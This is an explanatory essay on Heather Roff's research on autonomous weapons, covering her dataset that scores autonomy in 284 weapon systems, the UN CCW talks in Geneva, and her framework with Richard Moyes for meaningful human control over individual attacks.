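# Heather Roff's research on autonomous weapons at Arizona State University and New America

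## Who Heather Roff is and what the dispute over autonomous weapons was about

Heather M. Roff is a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched them on. As a research scientist at Arizona State University (ASU) and a fellow of New America, a Washington think tank, she compiled a dataset that scores the autonomy of 284 existing weapon systems. She and Richard Moyes of the London organisation Article 36 wrote an account of what "meaningful human control" over such weapons requires. She also argued before states at the United Nations in Geneva about how far they may leave the decision to kill to a machine.

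### Posts and funding

Roff came to weapons research from political theory. Her curriculum vitae lists a doctorate from the University of Colorado at Boulder in 2010 and a first book, in 2013, on Kant and the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to shield its people from atrocities. In the Carnegie Council interview *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning*, she traced her interest in military robots to the troubling reasoning that some people are "not really worth human lives", so a state will "just send machines". Finding that robots were easy to hack then led her to cybersecurity.

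From 2015 to 2017, Roff held research posts at both ASU's Global Security Initiative and the University of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. At New America, she was a non-resident cybersecurity fellow from 2015 to 2017 and a non-resident Future of War fellow from 2016 to 2018. She joined the AI company DeepMind in 2017 and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in 2018.

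Most of the work on autonomous weapons drew on one grant. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, gives the sum as $136,918, from a programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project had donated the money for the programme. ASU held the grant in partnership with Article 36. In their project slides, Roff and Moyes, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, set out three aims:

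- data, meaning a public record of the automated capacities of weapons from the five largest arms exporters;
- concepts, meaning a framework for meaningful human control, which they would develop with engineers, philosophers, military lawyers, governments and campaigners;
- impact, meaning an influence on international policy and norms.

Article 36 was to take the results to diplomats. It had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. The project was therefore meant to serve advocacy as well as scholarship from the start.

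### Why the weapons are in dispute

Armed forces already use weapons that attack on their own within narrow limits. Speakers described several at a meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which published the proceedings as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) guards military bases. Once a commander decides to switch it on, its computer detects, tracks and fires at incoming rounds, while the commander watches and can stop it. Trophy, a system for tanks, uses radar to detect an incoming grenade, calculates whether the grenade will hit, and if so fires small metal balls at it.

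The dispute was mostly about weapons that would have a wider choice of targets and operate over larger areas for longer. In an interview with ASU News, *Are we entering an age of killer robots?* (2016), Roff granted that they had advantages, such as lower cost, fewer soldiers at risk, and the ability to operate underwater or where an enemy jams communications. She thought the dangers were greater: an arms race, malfunctions, attacks on one's own side, conflicts that escalate by accident, and governments that can more easily deny what they have done or turn the machines on their own populations. She objected to comparisons with the Terminator films, which she thought distracted from weapons that armies might be unable to test or predict under combat conditions.

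Much of the argument concerns three duties in the law of armed conflict. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a market. Under distinction, the commander may aim at the store but not at the market. Under proportionality, the commander must call off the strike if the expected harm to traders and shoppers would be excessive compared with the military gain. Under precaution, the commander must take care to spare them, perhaps by rechecking the intelligence, choosing a smaller bomb, or waiting until the market closes.

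A commander who switches on C-RAM for a short time, over a known base, can make most of these judgments beforehand. That is much harder with a weapon that searches a region for hours and might reach the store just as the market fills. According to Kumar, Roff answered that the commander has "a moral obligation to undertake precaution and proportionality in each attack", and cannot pass that obligation to a machine, which is not a moral agent. Israel's delegation took a different view in Geneva in 2015, saying that people would apply their judgment throughout research, programming, testing and the decision to use a weapon, and that the weapons themselves "will not actually be making decisions". Both sides wanted human judgment, but they disagreed over whether judgment exercised in advance can cover an attack whose circumstances nobody could foresee.

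### The talks in Geneva

States took up these questions under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, as they did for blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons had first come up at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. That November, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the CCW's members agreed by consensus to discuss them.

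Three informal meetings of experts followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, each lasting about a week. The meetings had no power to negotiate a treaty. Academics and other specialists gave presentations, and delegates questioned them and stated their governments' views. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, found wide agreement at the second meeting that weapons able to kill without human control should be controlled, but no consensus on how.

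The phrase "meaningful human control" drew about as much suspicion as support. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's own account of the 2015 meeting, Wareham (2015) counted 18 states that expressed interest in the phrase during the opening debate. France called it too vague, India said its doubts had deepened, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2016) recorded that 14 states supported a ban by the end of the 2016 meeting, though many delegations insisted that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, got both camps to accept a third wording, "appropriate human involvement".

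That meeting recommended a more formal body, and the CCW's members created it at their review conference of 12–16 December 2016. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), this Group of Governmental Experts would be open to all states and meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The campaign had wanted this step because a formal group creates an expectation of some concrete result, though it was still well short of a mandate to negotiate a ban.

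### Roff's part in the talks

Roff first addressed the states as an invited expert on 14 April 2015. The speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists her affiliation as the University of Denver, where she taught until that year. She sat on a panel about the "military rationale" for autonomous weapons with Elizabeth Quintana, from a British defence institute, and Wolfgang Richter, from a German one. Wareham combined the three speakers' points in one summary. It lists wider military reach, possible savings and better awareness of the battlefield as advantages. Its concerns are unintended consequences, arms races, the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters, and use by armed groups or in police work.

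The ICRC held the next meeting on 15–16 March 2016 in Versoix, Switzerland, with representatives of 20 states. Roff spoke on missiles, loitering munitions (which circle an area before they strike) and sensor-fused munitions, using an early version of the dataset that covered more than 230 weapons.

On 11 April 2016 she returned to the CCW as one of six experts in a session called "mapping autonomy". According to Wareham, she spoke about the state of military technology and gave examples of autonomy in the functions that matter most for an attack. ASU News reports that she also covered the unintended risks of autonomous weapons. Delegates at the meeting also had the briefing paper on meaningful human control she had written with Moyes.

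The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016) lists Roff as a delegate to the December review conference under the campaign's own name, beside its coordinator, Mary Wareham. Roff and Moyes write that they both spoke at a side event hosted by Canada. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists only one Canadian side event that week, on 13 December, and its topic was the legal review of new weapons. For the conference, Roff had also written a paper on the choice between "control" and "judgment".

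The states heard from Roff as an independent expert while she belonged to a campaign for a ban. Her membership matters for the more contestable claims about risk, but it is no reason to dismiss the evidence, much of which others can check against public sources.

Roff's list of publications for 2016 includes two essays for general readers. She wrote about the danger of using autonomous weapons to fight a war of attrition in *Slate* on 7 April. In *Wired* on 6 September, she and Peter W. Singer called for the next US president to have a policy on autonomous weapons.

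### Three definitions and Roff's complaints

After three years of talks, the states still had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In a University of Oxford lecture in October 2016, Roff criticized each of the three best-known definitions.

In Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, the US Defense Department defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. Roff objected to the word "select." "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked in Kumar's article. A missile might compare sensor readings with a stored library of enemy radars and fire when it finds a match. One could say that the missile selected its target, or equally that people selected it when they compiled the library and the missile only detected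 an instance of it. Roff told the ICRC meeting that "detection" was often the better word for what existing weapons do. Even anti-ship missiles that pick one ship out of several seemed to her to be ranking them by criteria fixed in advance.

If detecting a target counts as selecting it, armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades, but if selecting means something closer to choosing, they may have none. Roff complained in the lecture that the Pentagon counted no existing weapon as autonomous, although C-RAM seems to fit the directive's wording. One participant at the ICRC meeting suggested that C-RAM and similar weapons are not "lethal" autonomous weapons because they fire at objects, but the 2012 definition makes no such exception.

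The Defense Department replaced the directive on 25 January 2023. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, noted in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the central requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", survived word for word. The testing requirement became softer, as tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended rather than "ensure" it. Other rules became stricter. A weapon must keep its attacks within an area, as well as a period, that fits the commander's intentions, and substantial changes to an approved weapon can require a new senior review. The new text still refers to weapons that "select and engage" targets.

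Britain defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Its delegation told the 2016 meeting that a fully autonomous weapon would be "capable of understanding, interpreting and applying high level intent and direction", and would decide for itself whether to act, without human oversight. Roff thought that nothing would ever meet this standard, and that a British promise never to acquire such a weapon would mean no more than a promise never to use unicorns. Britain's 2015 statement that these weapons "do not exist and may never exist" supports her first point. In 2016 Britain also wanted existing "highly automated weapons", presumably including C-RAM, kept out of the discussion.

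Her further argument that no commander would want such a weapon is less convincing. In the lecture, she took the British definition to mean a system outside the chain of command, which armies do not want. But a machine that understood its commander's intent could work inside the chain of command, as a good junior officer does, and some commanders might want it very much.

The ICRC defined an autonomous weapon by its "critical functions", as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It took "select" to mean "search for or detect, identify, track, select", which included both of the meanings Roff had asked about in the American definition. C-RAM clearly meets the ICRC's definition. Roff called the definition functionalist and objected that its list of functions was an open-ended set of examples that left the boundary unclear. Some participants at Versoix raised a related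 worry, that a definition is too broad to use for regulation if it includes weapons states already regard as lawful.

The ICRC had deliberately chosen a broad definition because it wanted to examine weapons already in service and find out what kept their use lawful. It was not proposing to ban everything the definition covered. That seems a fair defence of the definition for research, though it would not help a diplomat who had to draft a prohibition.

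Roff raised a difficulty for all three definitions at the same meeting. She expected autonomy to appear first when armed forces combine older weapons that are not autonomous individually. Aircraft, ships and ground vehicles might share data and release loitering munitions across a wide area. The commander would choose the area and the kind of target, such as air defences, without knowing which targets the group would destroy. Someone who inspected each weapon separately could miss the group's autonomy. The American rule of 2023 would limit the area and duration of such an operation, but a commander could respect both limits and still not know what the weapons would hit.

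Delegates had little evidence to settle any of this. Kumar reports that in three years of meetings, they typically mentioned only two or three weapons in service, such as C-RAM and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. The ICRC asked for more information about what states already had, and Roff responded with the dataset, which records a weapon's capabilities one by one.

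## How the dataset measured autonomy in existing weapons

Roff wanted the dataset to give delegates more examples to argue about and to show how weapons had changed. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she explained that many weapons in service are old designs that armed forces upgrade one component at a time. A "block 3" version may therefore do much more by itself than the "block 1" version did decades earlier. By recording each system's functions and the date it entered service, Roff hoped to show what armed forces had in the 1960s, what they have now, and how new autonomy is.

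### Which weapons Roff included

Roff started with the five largest arms exporters, as ranked by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI): the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Using only public information, she identified the systems that each country had deployed from its own largest manufacturers. She also included some weapons still in development, flagged as such, to show where the technology was heading.

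On their project slides, Roff and Moyes put the percentages 31, 27, 5, 5 and 5 beside the five countries. These match the countries' shares of world arms exports for 2010–14 in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2014* (Wezeman and Wezeman, 2015). *Developments in arms transfers, 2014*, by Wezeman, Perlo-Freeman and Wezeman, gives the more exact figures of 31.1, 26.5, 5.4, 5.2 and 5.2. The percentages therefore explain why Roff chose these countries. They add up to only 73 and don't show how many weapons she coded from each country.

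The number of weapons also varies between accounts. Roff told the ICRC's meeting in March 2016 that she had more than 230. The report and data were public by 27 September, when *AI on the Battlefield* (Rosenzweig 2016) discussed them, and news coverage of the release gave a total of 284. Yet Roff said "about 250" in the November interview, and the slides give 256 even though they list events as late as December. Most likely the dataset grew during the year and the lower figures were out of date or rounded.

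Export rank is a poor guide to autonomy in weapons, though it is a sensible way to find large arms industries. SIPRI measures the volume of major weapons each country delivers abroad, and a country can build very advanced munitions without selling many ships or fighter aircraft. Israel ranked tenth, with 2.4 per cent of world exports, and South Korea fifteenth, with 0.8 per cent, so the rule excludes both. But Israel makes the Harpy, one of the few weapons that delegates kept citing, and South Korea makes armed sentry guns. Israel and the United States were also the main suppliers of drones in 2010–14, although nearly all the drones exported in those years were unarmed. Roff was aware of the problem in principle, and her analysis of the data warned that regional powers "such as Israel" might destabilize their regions by using or exporting autonomous weapons.

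The rule also excludes Britain, which was fifth in 2005–2009 but fell to sixth when China overtook it. Roff may not have applied the rule strictly. Article 36's announcement, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), shows a Typhoon aircraft carrying Brimstone missiles and describes Brimstone as one of the systems in the study. Brimstone is a British missile, but it might have qualified because its manufacturer, MBDA, is a European company with a large French branch.

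The dataset counts types of weapon, so a missile that an army owns by the thousand counts once, and so does a prototype. This is enough to show that far more than three weapons have autonomous functions, but it is a weak basis for claims about how common those functions are. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted users instead of manufacturers, which is more useful for estimating how many states a treaty would affect. They found at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can attack on their own under human supervision.

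### Fifteen variables and three indices

Roff and Moyes list 15 key variables on the slides. Fourteen are yes/no questions, which Roff coded as 1 or 0. The other, fire control, runs from 0 to 4. She then combined the variables into three indices.

| Index | Variables |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Mobility; navigation; homing; persistence |
| Self-direction | Defensive target identification; offensive target identification; target image discrimination; target ranking; acquisition; "Weapon Multi" |
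| Self-determination | Engagement decision; automatic sharing of communications; goal-setting and planning; modification of its own goals; learning and adaptation |

Homing is the ability to follow a target that a person or the weapon has identified. Persistence presumably means staying in an area for a long time, and target image discrimination means comparing what the sensors pick up with a stored library of images. Fire control is one of the 15 variables but is not in any of the indices, while the self-direction index includes "Weapon Multi," which is not one of the 15. They may be the same thing, or "Weapon Multi" may be a multiplier that Roff derived from fire control.

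Roff also gave different totals for the variables, 13 or 14 in her Oxford lecture and about 20 in the interview. These are probably consistent. The dataset has 14 yes/no variables, or 13 if the two kinds of target identification count as one. The total of about 20 probably includes descriptive entries she mentioned in the interview, such as whether a weapon operates in the air or at sea and when it entered service.

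Each index is a "weighted, normalized sum" with a maximum of 1.0. For yes/no variables, the simplest formula that fits this description is

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

where each *x* is 1 if the weapon has the capacity and 0 if it does not, and each *w* is the weight of that capacity.

If, for illustration, all the weights are equal, a homing missile scores 3/4 on self-mobility because it can move, navigate and home in on a target but cannot stay over an area. A loitering munition that can do all four scores 1. A fixed gun that defends a base and makes its own decision to engage incoming shells scores 0 on self-mobility. It scores 1/5 on self-determination because it does not share data, plan, change its goals or learn.

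The gun's score of 1/5 is a problem for anyone who wants to use the index in a legal debate, because the gun attacks without a human decision. An imaginary missile might share data, make plans, revise its goals and learn, but attack only after a person has approved the target. It would score 4/5, far above the gun. A weapon that does nothing on the list except share data would get 1/5, the same as the gun.

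Different weights could correct the ranking. If the engagement decision has weight *w* and the other four capacities have weight 1 each, the gun scores *w*/(*w* + 4) and the missile scores 4/(*w* + 4). The gun scores higher only if *w* is greater than 4, so the engagement decision must count for more than the other four capacities combined. Roff said in the interview that she weighted the variables "in different ways", but neither the interview nor the slides give the weights.

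The yes/no entries are therefore more useful than the indices. Readers can use them to find every weapon that makes its own engagement decision, however the indices are weighted. Article 36 directed readers to ASU's website for the database and an accompanying analysis. A spreadsheet of the weapons and their developers also came with the delegates' briefing paper, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' page for Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*.

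The entries are also limited by what is public. Manufacturers advertise what a weapon can do, while armed forces keep its limits and their rules for using it secret. A brochure may show that a missile can search for targets by itself, but not whether any commander lets it do so. Public information is probably scarcest for Russia and China, which may be why the slides have an unexplained asterisk beside China.

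Some entries also depend on how the coder interprets a word such as "select". In the Oxford lecture, Roff suggested that purely defensive guns might only detect targets rather than select them. A coder who took that view might enter 0 for such a gun's engagement decision, which would lower its self-determination score from 1/5 to zero.

### What Roff found

Most "smart" weapons have high self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, have self-determination, according to Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*. This does not mean that people still decide on every attack. The Fiscal Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?* gives Aegis warships, which can fire defensive missiles automatically, as an example of what the survey found. If Roff coded Aegis as making its own engagement decision, it has one of the five self-determination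 capacities but still scores low.

Homing was the most common capacity and, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, the earliest of the targeting technologies. The article dates homing missiles to the 1960s. Navies used homing torpedoes in the Second World War, so homing in general is older than that, but the article seems right that it came first, since weapons could follow a target long before they could pick one out.

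Roff found that only a few deployed systems combined loitering with image or signal matching, but that systems in development often did. This finding is the most relevant to Geneva. Roff called the combination "a new frontier of autonomy". A homing missile pursues a target that someone has identified, while a weapon with both capacities starts with a library of possible targets, such as images or radar signatures, and waits over an area until something matches.

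She gave a military reason for the trend. Stealth drones are meant to destroy air defences deep in enemy territory, where they may lose contact with their operators, so they would have to share data with other drones when they could and make new plans when the situation changed. In a *Foreign Policy* article that Conn quotes, Roff wrote that the trend had less to do with hardware than with communications, learning and target identification, including telling friend from foe. Armed forces wanted to give weapons "more things and vaguer tasks". If so, newer weapons will need the self-determination capacities that existing ones mostly lack. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence about deployed weapons, because it depends partly on what developers hope to build.

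Roff also drew a more political conclusion, that armed forces were developing autonomy not to fight alongside people "but to displace them". US officials at the time were promoting "centaur warfighting", in which people and machines work as a team, and she thought the data contradicted them. Her conclusion goes further than the variables allow. Apart perhaps from fire control, none of the 15 records whether an operator supervises the weapon, approves its targets or can call it off. Because the dataset covers what weapons can do by themselves, it will naturally show a lot of displacement and very little teamwork. A long-range missile spares a pilot a dangerous flight, for example, but a commander may still choose the target.

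### Autonomy as an emergent property

The three indices come from a theory of autonomy that Roff explained in the University of Oxford lecture, soon after the data went online. She rejected two common ways of thinking about autonomy.

One approach sorts machines into two classes. Automated machines are simple and predictable, like a production line, while autonomous ones are complex and unpredictable. Roff noted that people often define "autonomous" only as whatever is not automated, which explains little. The alternative is a single scale, and her example was the ten levels of automation that the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a colleague proposed in the 1970s, which run from a person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Roff found the steps arbitrary. She also pointed out that the scale does not measure one thing throughout, because most of the levels between the two ends describe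 how the person and the machine interact.

Roff herself proposed that autonomy emerges from a combination of capacities. Every function of a weapon might be merely automated, but when engineers combine the functions in a certain way, the whole becomes "more than the sum of its parts". She pictured a space with three axes, one for each index, where autonomy would appear somewhere in the region of high scores on all three.

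Roff offered two analogies. A few grains of sand are not a pile, but enough of them are, and no exact number marks the change. Water is wet, although a single molecule of it is not. The water analogy suits her argument better because wetness depends on how the molecules interact. The sand analogy illustrates a vague boundary on a single scale, the number of grains, and she had just rejected using a single scale.

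But an index that adds capacities together cannot represent how they interact. In the formula above, gaining a capacity always raises the score by its weight divided by the total, whatever else the weapon can do. If autonomy is emergent, the effect of gaining a capacity should depend on the weapon's other capacities. For example, the ability to stay over an area for hours makes a camera drone more useful. If a weapon that matches images and decides when to attack gains the same ability, people no longer know where, when or what it will strike.

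Persistence, image discrimination and the engagement decision are in three different indices, so no single index measures the combination. A fixed sentry gun with all three capacities, along with target identification and acquisition, could watch a border for days and choose whom to shoot. With equal weights, it would still score only 1/4 on self-mobility and 1/5 on self-determination, far from the corner of the space where Roff expected autonomy to emerge.

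One remedy would be to multiply the three entries instead of adding them, so that the result is 1 only when a weapon has all three capacities and 0 otherwise. That requires a theory of which combinations matter, and Roff did not yet have one. She told her audience that she was still thinking the idea through and that her three-dimensional graph was only a visual aid. She and Moyes also described the scores as a way to show trends and relative differences. The indices can show these, but they measure components of autonomy without setting a threshold at which a weapon becomes autonomous.

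The dataset's variables also measure much simpler abilities than the self-determination in Roff's lecture, which involved applying general principles to particular situations and even something like emotion to guide the machine's judgment. For example, a drone gets a point if it automatically passes its data to another drone. A high score on the index therefore would not show that a weapon had the kind of mind she described.

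### Other surveys and the weapons of today

SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), published a year later, covers a similar subject and also uses a dataset. It examines autonomy in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (how systems work together) and the management of a system's own "health". It then reviews existing air defences, active protection systems for vehicles, robotic sentries, guided munitions and loitering weapons.

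Sorting weapons by type is more useful for writing rules than scoring them with Roff's indices. An air defence system and a loitering munition may both attack without further human action, but the first defends a known place against incoming fire, while the second searches for targets. Delegates can discuss a rule for loitering weapons, but they would probably not negotiate a treaty on weapons that score above 0.6. Roff's approach is better for following a single function across very different weapons, as she did with homing.

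The German institute SWP (2015) had already tried a scoring system, the "multidimensional autonomy risk assessment", which rates a weapon on several scales. For CARACaS, an American control system for unmanned vehicles, SWP assessed a single vehicle and a swarm separately. Roff's dataset scores each weapon by itself, even though she told the ICRC that autonomy would probably appear first in groups of weapons. Its only indication of what a group might do is the variable for shared communications.

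Since then, the combination she called a new frontier has moved into regular use. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes current weapons that loiter, search for targets and strike, while the operator sets the target types and the area, or "kill box". The key case in Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* is Ukraine, whose army reportedly uses loitering munitions that release force without human approval in the last stage of flight. Practice varies, however. Two Ukrainian soldiers quoted by War Room (2025) opposed fully autonomous targeting, and one of them, a drone pilot, wanted AI to help only after a person had identified the threat.

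Roff's variables can describe this difference. If a person picks out a tank and the drone only follows it after losing its radio link, the drone is homing, which is the oldest capacity in the dataset. If the drone picks out the tank and attacks without approval, its engagement decision variable changes from 0 to 1. With equal weights, its self-determination score would rise by only 1/5, and this is again too little for the most important change.

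The variables are less useful for telling old targeting technology from new. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes algorithms trained on detailed data about one kind of target, such as Russian tanks. War Room reports that a Ukrainian non-profit has collected two million hours of battlefield video and uses it to train a model to spot targets, among other things. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, published in May 2025, argues that such AI-powered weapons need their own rules, partly because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

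In Roff's scheme, a missile that checks images against a fixed library and a drone with a trained neural network could both score 1 for target image discrimination. The variable for learning might not separate them either, since the network may have done all its learning before launch. An updated dataset would need to record how a weapon came to recognize its targets, and whether the way it recognizes them can change after a commander has approved it for use.

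## What meaningful human control requires

The dataset records what weapons can do without people. It contains no rule for what people must still do, and Roff and Moyes tried to supply one in their briefing paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting.

Moyes's organisation, Article 36, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" three years earlier in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. A minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Both statements could be true if "human control" meant only that somebody had set the aircraft's mission. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. It listed three requirements: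 adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

### Two premises and an open word

Roff and Moyes start from the premise that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Their second premise is that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense.

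Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the second premise with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but understands the missile, the likely target and the situation well enough to judge whether firing is lawful. The premise therefore requires understanding, but does not require people to see the target themselves.

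Together the premises rule out unsupervised machines and uninformed operators who just press a button, but they don't settle how much more control is necessary. Roff and Moyes deliberately left that for states to work out, and used "meaningful" to mark the unfinished work, because they thought the choice of where to draw the line would be political. In a companion paper for Article 36, Moyes pointed out that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would need just as much explanation. He preferred "meaningful" partly because it was general and partly because it suggested human meaning rather than an administrative procedure.

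In the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the last three words probably matter more than "meaningful". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were already leaving them out. Without them, control over a weapon system could mean only that engineers had designed it well, with nobody involved in any particular attack.

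### The four elements

Roff and Moyes propose four elements of meaningful human control, the first of which is technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon responds in expected ways within known limits. A reliable one seldom fails, and fails safely when it does. Transparency means operators can find out what goals the system is pursuing and why it acted as it did, through an interface that suits its real users rather than "an ideal user in a lab". Designers do most of this work.

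Users also need accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context. A commander must know what the attack should achieve and avoid, which objects the weapon will treat as targets, what its warhead does, and who is in the area. Many people and machines may contribute to this knowledge, but Moyes adds that it must all come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgment.

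The next element is timely action, with the possibility of timely intervention. A person must start the weapon while the information is still current, and there must be a way to step in afterwards. Roff and Moyes let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept intervention by "another system, process, or human". This allows very fast defensive guns, but an automatic cut-off could also satisfy the element with nobody watching. The requirement for possible intervention may also be too strict, since, as Horowitz and Scharre observe, nobody has ever been able to recall a thrown rock. Moyes avoids that problem in his version by suggesting that intervention may be necessary for systems that operate over a longer period.

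The last element is accountability. Specific people must answer for the outcome and know beforehand that they will. Whoever launches the attack usually bears the main responsibility, but the organisations that build the weapon and supply the information also bear some.

Roff and Moyes spread these duties over three layers. Before hostilities, engineers, buyers and trainers determine how controllable a weapon will be, and they should specify where it is safe to use, because its predictability depends on its surroundings. Roff and Moyes cite the biologists who halted recombinant DNA research in the 1970s as proof that scientists can restrain their own field. But they doubt that weapon makers will design for human control unless outsiders demand it. During hostilities, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards,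 an accountability system deals with failures in the other two layers.

Roff and Moyes argue on legal grounds that good design cannot replace a commander's judgment during hostilities. Israel's delegation, by contrast, had stressed judgment exercised in advance.

### The argument from the law on attacks

The argument has four steps:

1. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, demands precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
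2. Those who plan and decide are human beings, because the law addresses people and not machines.
3. They owe this judgment attack by attack, at the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements.
4. A weapon may therefore not move from one attack to the next unless a person has judged the new attack and ordered it.

Moyes supports the argument with related rules. An attack must aim at a specific military objective whose destruction offers a military advantage at the time, and there must be a way to cancel or suspend the attack. A general judgment that enemy radars are lawful targets does not establish that a particular radar is a lawful target the next day.

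Article 57 is clear enough. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the article's precautions as customary law, which would bind them anyway.

Both sides also agree that the duty falls on people. But a commander who must verify a target may rely on a computer for part of the work, and giving the commander this duty doesn't settle how large that part may be. Moyes replies that programming the judgment into the weapon abandons human legal agency, because it breaks the case-by-case structure of the rules. His reply depends on the claim that commanders must make a judgment for each attack.

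That claim is reasonable, because if commanders judged only whole campaigns, a campaign could count as proportionate even though one of its strikes killed thirty people to destroy a truck. Roff and Moyes are less convincing when they insist on the tactical level and hold that orders from operational or strategic commanders cannot establish control over an attack. Article 57 also covers those who "plan" an attack, and Horowitz and Scharre describe air strikes in which lawyers, staff and commanders choose a fixed target that the pilot only has to hit. Whatever their rank, these planners can make a highly specific judgment about the attack.

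Roff and Moyes admit the most serious difficulty, which is that the limits of an individual attack "are not defined in practical terms". One attack can include many shots at many targets, and nobody has settled how far apart the targets may be or how long the attack may last. A government could call a day of strikes across a province one attack, judge it once in the morning, and still obey the rule in step 4.

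Roff and Moyes answer that a requirement for meaningful human control would stop governments from stretching the term "attack". As an argument from existing law, this is circular, because the requirement was supposed to follow from the duty to judge each attack, but now the meaning of "attack" depends on the requirement. It is better as an argument for a new agreement that keeps attacks small, and Moyes accepts that existing law is not enough to manage these weapons.

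Article 36's 2013 paper offers a way out of the circle by arguing that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each require "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". A single attack would then include only what one informed judgment can cover. One judgment could cover shooting down ten mortar shells that approach a base within two minutes, because each interception carries much the same risk, while attacking ten radars in ten towns would require a separate judgment for each.

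### A weapon that hunts radars

A loitering munition might search for air-defence radars, dive on the first signal that matches its library, and destroy itself in the explosion. It could search four square kilometres for ten minutes on a short mission, or 10,000 square kilometres for a day on a long one.

The rule in step 4 allows both missions because the munition strikes only once and so never moves from one attack to the next. The four elements, however, distinguish between the missions.

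| Element | Four square kilometres, ten minutes | 10,000 square kilometres, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Testers can check the weapon against the radars and terrain it will probably meet | The same weapon may meet signals and surroundings that nobody tested |
| Accurate information | The commander can know each radar and what is next to it | The commander knows the type of target, but not which radar the weapon will hit, or when |
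| Timely action and intervention | The intelligence is fresh, and the search soon ends by itself | The intelligence may be a day old, and the enemy may jam any order to stop |
| Accountability | The commander could foresee the strike and can answer for it | The commander can say that nobody could have foreseen it |

Time alone makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that civilians have a 2 per cent chance of moving in beside a given radar in any hour. The chance that they have arrived after *t* hours is

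$$1 - 0.98^{t}$$

which is about 0.3 per cent after ten minutes and 38 per cent after a day.

The short mission probably passes. The long one fails on information and perhaps on intervention. But the elements do not determine whether a mission between these two, such as an hour over a valley with a dozen known radars, would be acceptable. A limit on area and time would not be enough by itself either. Moyes notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller area of land, so a day-long search for warships on an empty ocean might pass.

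### Who is responsible when a strike goes wrong

Suppose the long mission ends with a strike on a radar beside a clinic. Roff and Moyes treat the weapon as a tool, not an agent, so responsibility stays with people. They also discuss command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders answerable for crimes by subordinates under their "effective control" if they failed to prevent or punish those crimes.

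This doctrine does not fit well with their view of the weapon as a tool, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. With a tool, a court would normally ask what the commander intended or knew, and this commander did not know about the clinic. Roff and Moyes also note that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in hostilities. They suggest that states could refine commanders' duties by drawing on recklessness, dereliction of duty, or strict liability, which requires no fault.

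The information element gives them a stronger answer, because if the law required commanders to know the context before a launch, this commander's ignorance of the clinic would be evidence of a breach instead of an excuse.

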